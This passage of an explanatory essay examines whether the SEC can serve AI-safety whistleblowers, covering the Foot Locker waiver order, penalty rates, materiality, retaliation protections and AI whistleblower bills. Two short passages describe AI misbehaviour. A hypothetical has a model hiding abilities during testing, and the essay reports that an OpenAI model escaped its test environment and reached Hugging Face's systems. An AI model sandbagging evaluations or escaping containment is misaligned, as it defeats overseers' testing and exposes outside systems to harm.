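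The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) contains the same reasoning as the orders from before Atkins. The agency found that making people waive possible awards in exchange for severance was itself an impediment, even though it knew of no attempt to enforce the waiver and of nobody who had kept quiet because of it. Foot Locker had started removing the clause in March 2024, before the SEC contacted it, but some templates kept it until June. The SEC took the company's cooperation into account but still imposed a penalty.

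The SEC acted against Foot Locker almost two years after the last of the company's contracts, so the time that has passed does not rule out a case against OpenAI. OpenAI's published exit release also has the same basic structure, in that it lets employees report to regulators but then has them waive money. But Foot Locker's waiver expressly covered whistleblower awards, and OpenAI could still argue that its own did not cover them.

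Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) describes the case as the first settlement of its kind since January 2025 and the first under Atkins. It concludes that the SEC will bring fewer of these cases but will still pursue language it sees as clearly unlawful. Freshfields' *The Foot Locker Signal in a Fragmenting Whistleblower System* (2026) goes further, arguing that the SEC is "narrowing and hardening", bringing fewer cases overall but strictly enforcing the rules that protect its whistleblower programme. Such cases are easy to prove, which suits an agency with fewer staff. But one settlement in about 16 months is weak evidence of strict enforcement, so I think Debevoise's reading is safer.

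The order also gave Foot Locker's former employees less than the OpenAI whistleblowers had requested for OpenAI's. It required Foot Locker to pay the penalty and commit no further violations, but did not require the company to contact the people who had signed.

The penalty comes to $1,000 per agreement. Debevoise suggests that the SEC calculated it that way and may do so again, although the order does not explain the figure. The table applies the rates from Foot Locker and four earlier cases to a hypothetical company with 1,000 contracts that each contain an unlawful award waiver. The number of such contracts at OpenAI, if there were any, is not public.

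| Case | Penalty | People or agreements | Rate for each | Hypothetical penalty for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot Locker (2026) | $148,000 | about 148 | $1,000 | $1 million |
| Monolith (2023) | $225,000 | 22 | about $10,200 | about $10.2 million |
| Brink's (2022) | $400,000 | at least 10,000 | at most $40 | at most $40,000 |
| Health Net (2016) | $340,000 | about 600 | about $570 | about $570,000 |
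| BlueLinx (2016) | $265,000 | about 160 | about $1,660 | about $1.7 million |

At Foot Locker's rate, the imaginary company would pay about $1 million, compared with D. E. Shaw's $10 million penalty and J.P. Morgan's $18 million. The SEC directly supervises those two financial firms, so their penalties are probably poor guides to what it would demand from an AI company. A $1 million fine would be about half the equity that Kokotajlo alone reportedly put at risk by refusing to sign.

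It would also fall just short of the threshold for a whistleblower award, which requires sanctions of more than $1 million. The whistleblowers would therefore receive no award unless the SEC also penalised the company for something else.

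## Can the SEC serve as a place to report AI safety concerns?

The SEC can act on an AI safety concern when a company has misled investors about it, so employees who can prove that a company lied about its safety work have good reason to contact the agency. If they believe a product is dangerous but it is lawful and accurately described, they usually have no securities violation to report and much weaker legal protection against retaliation.

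### How a safety concern becomes a securities violation

The SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown* describes the whistleblower programme as a way to gather information about "possible federal securities laws violations". Endangering the public is not in itself such a violation. Usually the company must also have made a materially false or misleading statement in connection with its securities. A statement is material if a reasonable investor would weigh it in deciding whether to buy or sell.

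Materiality is harder to judge for a risk than for a sales figure, because the harm may never happen. In Basic v. Levinson (1988), the Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and how much it would affect the company. A 1 per cent chance of an accident that would bankrupt an AI developer could therefore be material. But under this test, harm to the public matters only to the extent that it affects the company, for example through lawsuits or lost customers.

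Suppose an AI company raising money tells investors that it tested whether its latest model could help someone make a biological weapon, but an employee on the testing team knows that nobody ran the tests. The company has made a false statement to investors, who would probably care because a dangerous model could lead to lawsuits or a forced withdrawal. The employee can give the SEC the investor presentation and the internal records. The agency's staff would need to find out what the executives knew, but not how dangerous the model is.

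Suppose instead that the company ran every test it described, reported the results accurately and warned investors that its models might cause serious harm. An employee thinks the tests are too weak and that the model is hiding abilities that will appear after release. She may be right, and the danger may be far greater than in the first case, but she is disputing the company's judgement and the company hasn't misstated anything.

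The company's silence about the danger would not necessarily help her case. In Macquarie v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate the part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. An omission violates that part only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Her case would be much stronger if she found that executives privately agreed with her while telling investors the model was safe.

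Many real concerns fall between these two cases. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI publicly claimed to take security seriously, but that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Courts often treat a claim this general as too vague to mislead anyone. Evidence like his would contradict a more specific claim, such as a company telling investors that only a small team could reach its models. Saunders did not allege that OpenAI had told investors this.

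In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had told investors someone might misuse its users' data when it knew this had already happened. An AI company could face a similar accusation if, after a serious incident, it told investors only that it might lose control of a model.

### The case for reporting to the SEC

Kohn, the OpenAI whistleblowers' lawyer, thinks the safest way to report AI safety concerns is an anonymous filing with the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), according to Whistleblower Network News. He has a professional interest in this view, because his firm specialises in such cases. But the SEC's combination of anonymous filing, confidentiality and awards is hard to find elsewhere. Someone who goes only to a journalist or an outside safety group gets no award, because the SEC denies claims from people who did not submit their information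 to it.

The CFTC, which regulates futures and other derivatives, has a similar programme. It can also pay well, as Fuson reported in September in *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million* (2026). It is a less obvious place for an AI employee to report a safety concern, though, because the concern would have to involve a breach of commodities law.

In April 2026 the SEC awarded more than $50 million to someone who had helped early in an investigation of a company that misled investors about the success of one of its units, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026). This closely resembles the case of the missing tests, because proving that a company lied about safety tests would require the same basic comparison between what it told investors and what insiders knew.

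In 2021, lawyers for Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, filed at least eight SEC complaints that compared the company's public statements with its internal research on subjects such as Instagram's effects on teenagers. Misleading investors about harm to teenagers can be a securities offence, even though the harm itself is not. Haugen also gave her documents to Congress and the press, which led to much of the public effect of her disclosures. By early 2025, the SEC had announced no charges over her complaints.

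Sarah Wynn-Williams, another former employee of Facebook, now called Meta, reportedly filed a complaint with the SEC in 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley to Zuckerberg* (2025) lists allegations she brought to Grassley's office, including that Meta had targeted vulnerable teenagers, broken anti-corruption law and misled its shareholders. She also alleged that her severance agreement unlawfully stopped her from claiming an SEC award. The OpenAI whistleblowers had made a similar allegation about their agreements. She said Meta was seeking $50,000 for each disparaging statement she made. So even someone with a conventional securities complaint can face heavy pressure for speaking publicly, and the SEC's confidentiality does little to protect her once her name is known.

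Anonymity may also be hard to preserve inside an AI company. If only five people knew that a test had not taken place, the company might guess who reported it, even if the SEC carefully protected the source's identity.

### What the SEC cannot do well

Many of the harms that worry AI employees involve no obvious offence. In a letter quoted by the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, 22 groups wrote that insiders' warnings have often concerned conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". A good lawyer may still be able to bring such a warning to the SEC, because AI companies say a great deal about safety and some of it may be false. The outcome then depends on what the company has said, so a careless company that promises investors almost nothing may face less risk from the SEC than one that makes detailed commitments and breaks one.

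Investors' interests can also conflict with public safety. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports an interview in which Altman said OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". Delaying a profitable model might be one such decision. If a company openly tells investors that it will release models quickly and accept the risks, securities law gives them a chance to avoid the shares, but people the models might harm get no such choice.

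The SEC also has limited ability to assess AI safety risks or act on them. The SEC (2026) reports that its enforcement division has been hiring technologists and data specialists as well as lawyers and accountants, and the Dodd-Frank Act lets it share whistleblowers' information with some other authorities. Its ordinary skills would probably be enough in the case of the missing tests. But it would be poorly equipped to judge whether a test was too easy, and it has no general power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. A fine several years later might deter future false statements, but it would come too late to prevent an imminent release.

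A safety tip also has to compete with many others for the SEC's attention. The agency received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, although two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. Whistleblowers classified 11 per cent under corporate disclosures and financials, where a false safety claim would probably belong. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) interprets the agency's recent announcements as encouraging staff to open cases that fit the leadership's priorities. These include fraud and violations that undermine the integrity of company disclosures, so a well-documented lie about safety could still fit, but a technical disagreement would not.

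An employee who tells a manager about a concern before reporting it to the SEC can be fired without the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation. In Digital Realty v. Somers (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, had reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC, and the company fired him.

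An AI researcher who discovers missing tests would naturally tell a manager or use the company hotline. If the company fired her before she contacted the SEC, she could not claim double back pay under the Dodd-Frank Act. She can preserve that claim by reporting to the SEC first or at the same time, but she has to know the rule before she speaks up. The SEC can increase an award for someone who also uses internal channels. She must also reasonably believe that she is reporting a possible securities violation, so sending the SEC a memo about a lawful danger would not be enough.

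The SEC's whistleblower awards fell sharply in fiscal 2025 but rose in 2026 to more than $158 million across 65 awards, according to SEC figures in Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026). The agency made its first award of fiscal 2026 on 26 February, after a long run of denials, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for February 2026* (2026). Jacobin's *Trump's SEC Is Moving to Silence Investor Whistleblowers* reports that SEC chair Paul Atkins has argued that the programme creates "perverse incentives".

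One or two big cases can change a year's total, so new leadership alone may not explain the fall in 2025. The much larger 2024 total included about $98 million that two whistleblowers shared, according to Phillips & Cohen. Smoak, whose law firm represents whistleblowers, thinks the agency has become "more stingy" but still strongly supports the programme.

The totals are also a poor guide to what a typical successful whistleblower receives. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Awards Reach Historic Low in Award Size* counted about $88 million awarded to 25 people partway through fiscal 2026. Three of them received about $77 million of that, while 14 received less than $500,000 each. For someone with as much equity at stake as Kokotajlo, a typical award might not make up for the financial risk.

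### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after it raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI is not listed. It announced on 8 June that it had confidentially filed preliminary paperwork with the SEC but had not decided when to list (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying that "given everything happening with safety", it would be an "ill-advised moment".

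Whistleblowers have many more official statements to check once a company goes public. To sell shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement describing its business, finances and main risks, and it must then publish regular reports. A private company also breaks the law if it lies to investors, but an employee may never see what it told them.

The rules on omissions are also stricter. A company can be liable for leaving a required fact out of its registration statement, even if the omission does not make another sentence misleading. This slightly helps the employee who thinks a model is dangerous. She might have a violation to report if the company knew of a danger serious enough to threaten its business and left it out. Her own fear that the tests were too weak would still not be enough.

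In May 2026, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine other state attorneys general asked the SEC to scrutinise the registration documents for OpenAI's planned listing, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). They were worried about conflicts between Altman's personal investments and OpenAI's business dealings, and about state pension funds that might have to buy the shares. Their request had little to do with safety, but whistleblowers could test a company's safety claims against the same kind of documents.

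Listed companies also fall under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law passed after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. It protects employees who report suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. This fills much of the gap left by Digital Realty, because the employee does not have to contact the SEC first. An Anthropic employee who told a manager about a false statement to shareholders could now rely on this law. OpenAI's confidential filing does not give its staff the same protection. Altman has postponed the listing for safety reasons, which also delays this protection for employees who report false safety claims.

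More rules do not guarantee more enforcement. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* that SEC actions against public companies fell by 71 per cent in fiscal 2026. Shareholders can bring their own lawsuits, however, and if they sue over a false registration statement, they generally do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

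### Laws written for AI whistleblowers

Saunders told the Senate that insiders needed "a clear point of contact" and legal protection. He also wanted an independent oversight organisation and mandatory testing by third parties. Under these proposals, an employee could report a danger to the public without having to present it as a claim about investors.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025, would legally protect whistleblowers who report illegal conduct or warn of any "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass.

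*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses OpenAI's Hugging Face incident to explain the difference. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems through a previously unknown flaw. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. Grassley's bill would protect them if they reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific, without requiring them to identify a broken law. Federal law has long used this standard for government employees, so courts would not have to define it from scratch.

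California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a much higher threshold for reports of danger than the federal bill. The risk must be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that might kill ten people could meet the federal bill's standard but not California's.

| Law or proposal | What the employee reports | Who can receive the report | Status |
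|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act | A possible securities violation | The SEC | In force |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Suspected fraud or a breach of SEC rules at a listed company | A supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Illegal conduct or a "substantial and specific" danger | The company or the government | Pending in August 2026 |
| Defence-bill amendment | Nearly the same as Grassley's bill | The company or the government | Pending in August 2026 |
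| SB 53 | A catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 | The company or the authorities | In force in California |

SB 53's main protection against retaliation covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered a problem by chance might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility. By contrast, Sayidali and colleagues praise the defence-bill amendment for covering contractors as well as employees, although Whistleblower Network News describes Grassley's original bill as covering contractors too.

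SB 53 may still be more useful than the SEC for the employee who knows about the missing tests. It forbids AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. She could report the false claim about biological-weapons tests to California's attorney general without showing that it mattered to shareholders. The employee who thinks the tests are too weak could also report her concern there, if the law covers her job and she has reasonable grounds to believe the danger is catastrophic.

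The federal proposals would help more of the people California leaves out, but Congress had passed neither when Sayidali and colleagues wrote on 20 August 2026. They thought the defence bill gave Grassley's proposal its best chance of a vote. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.
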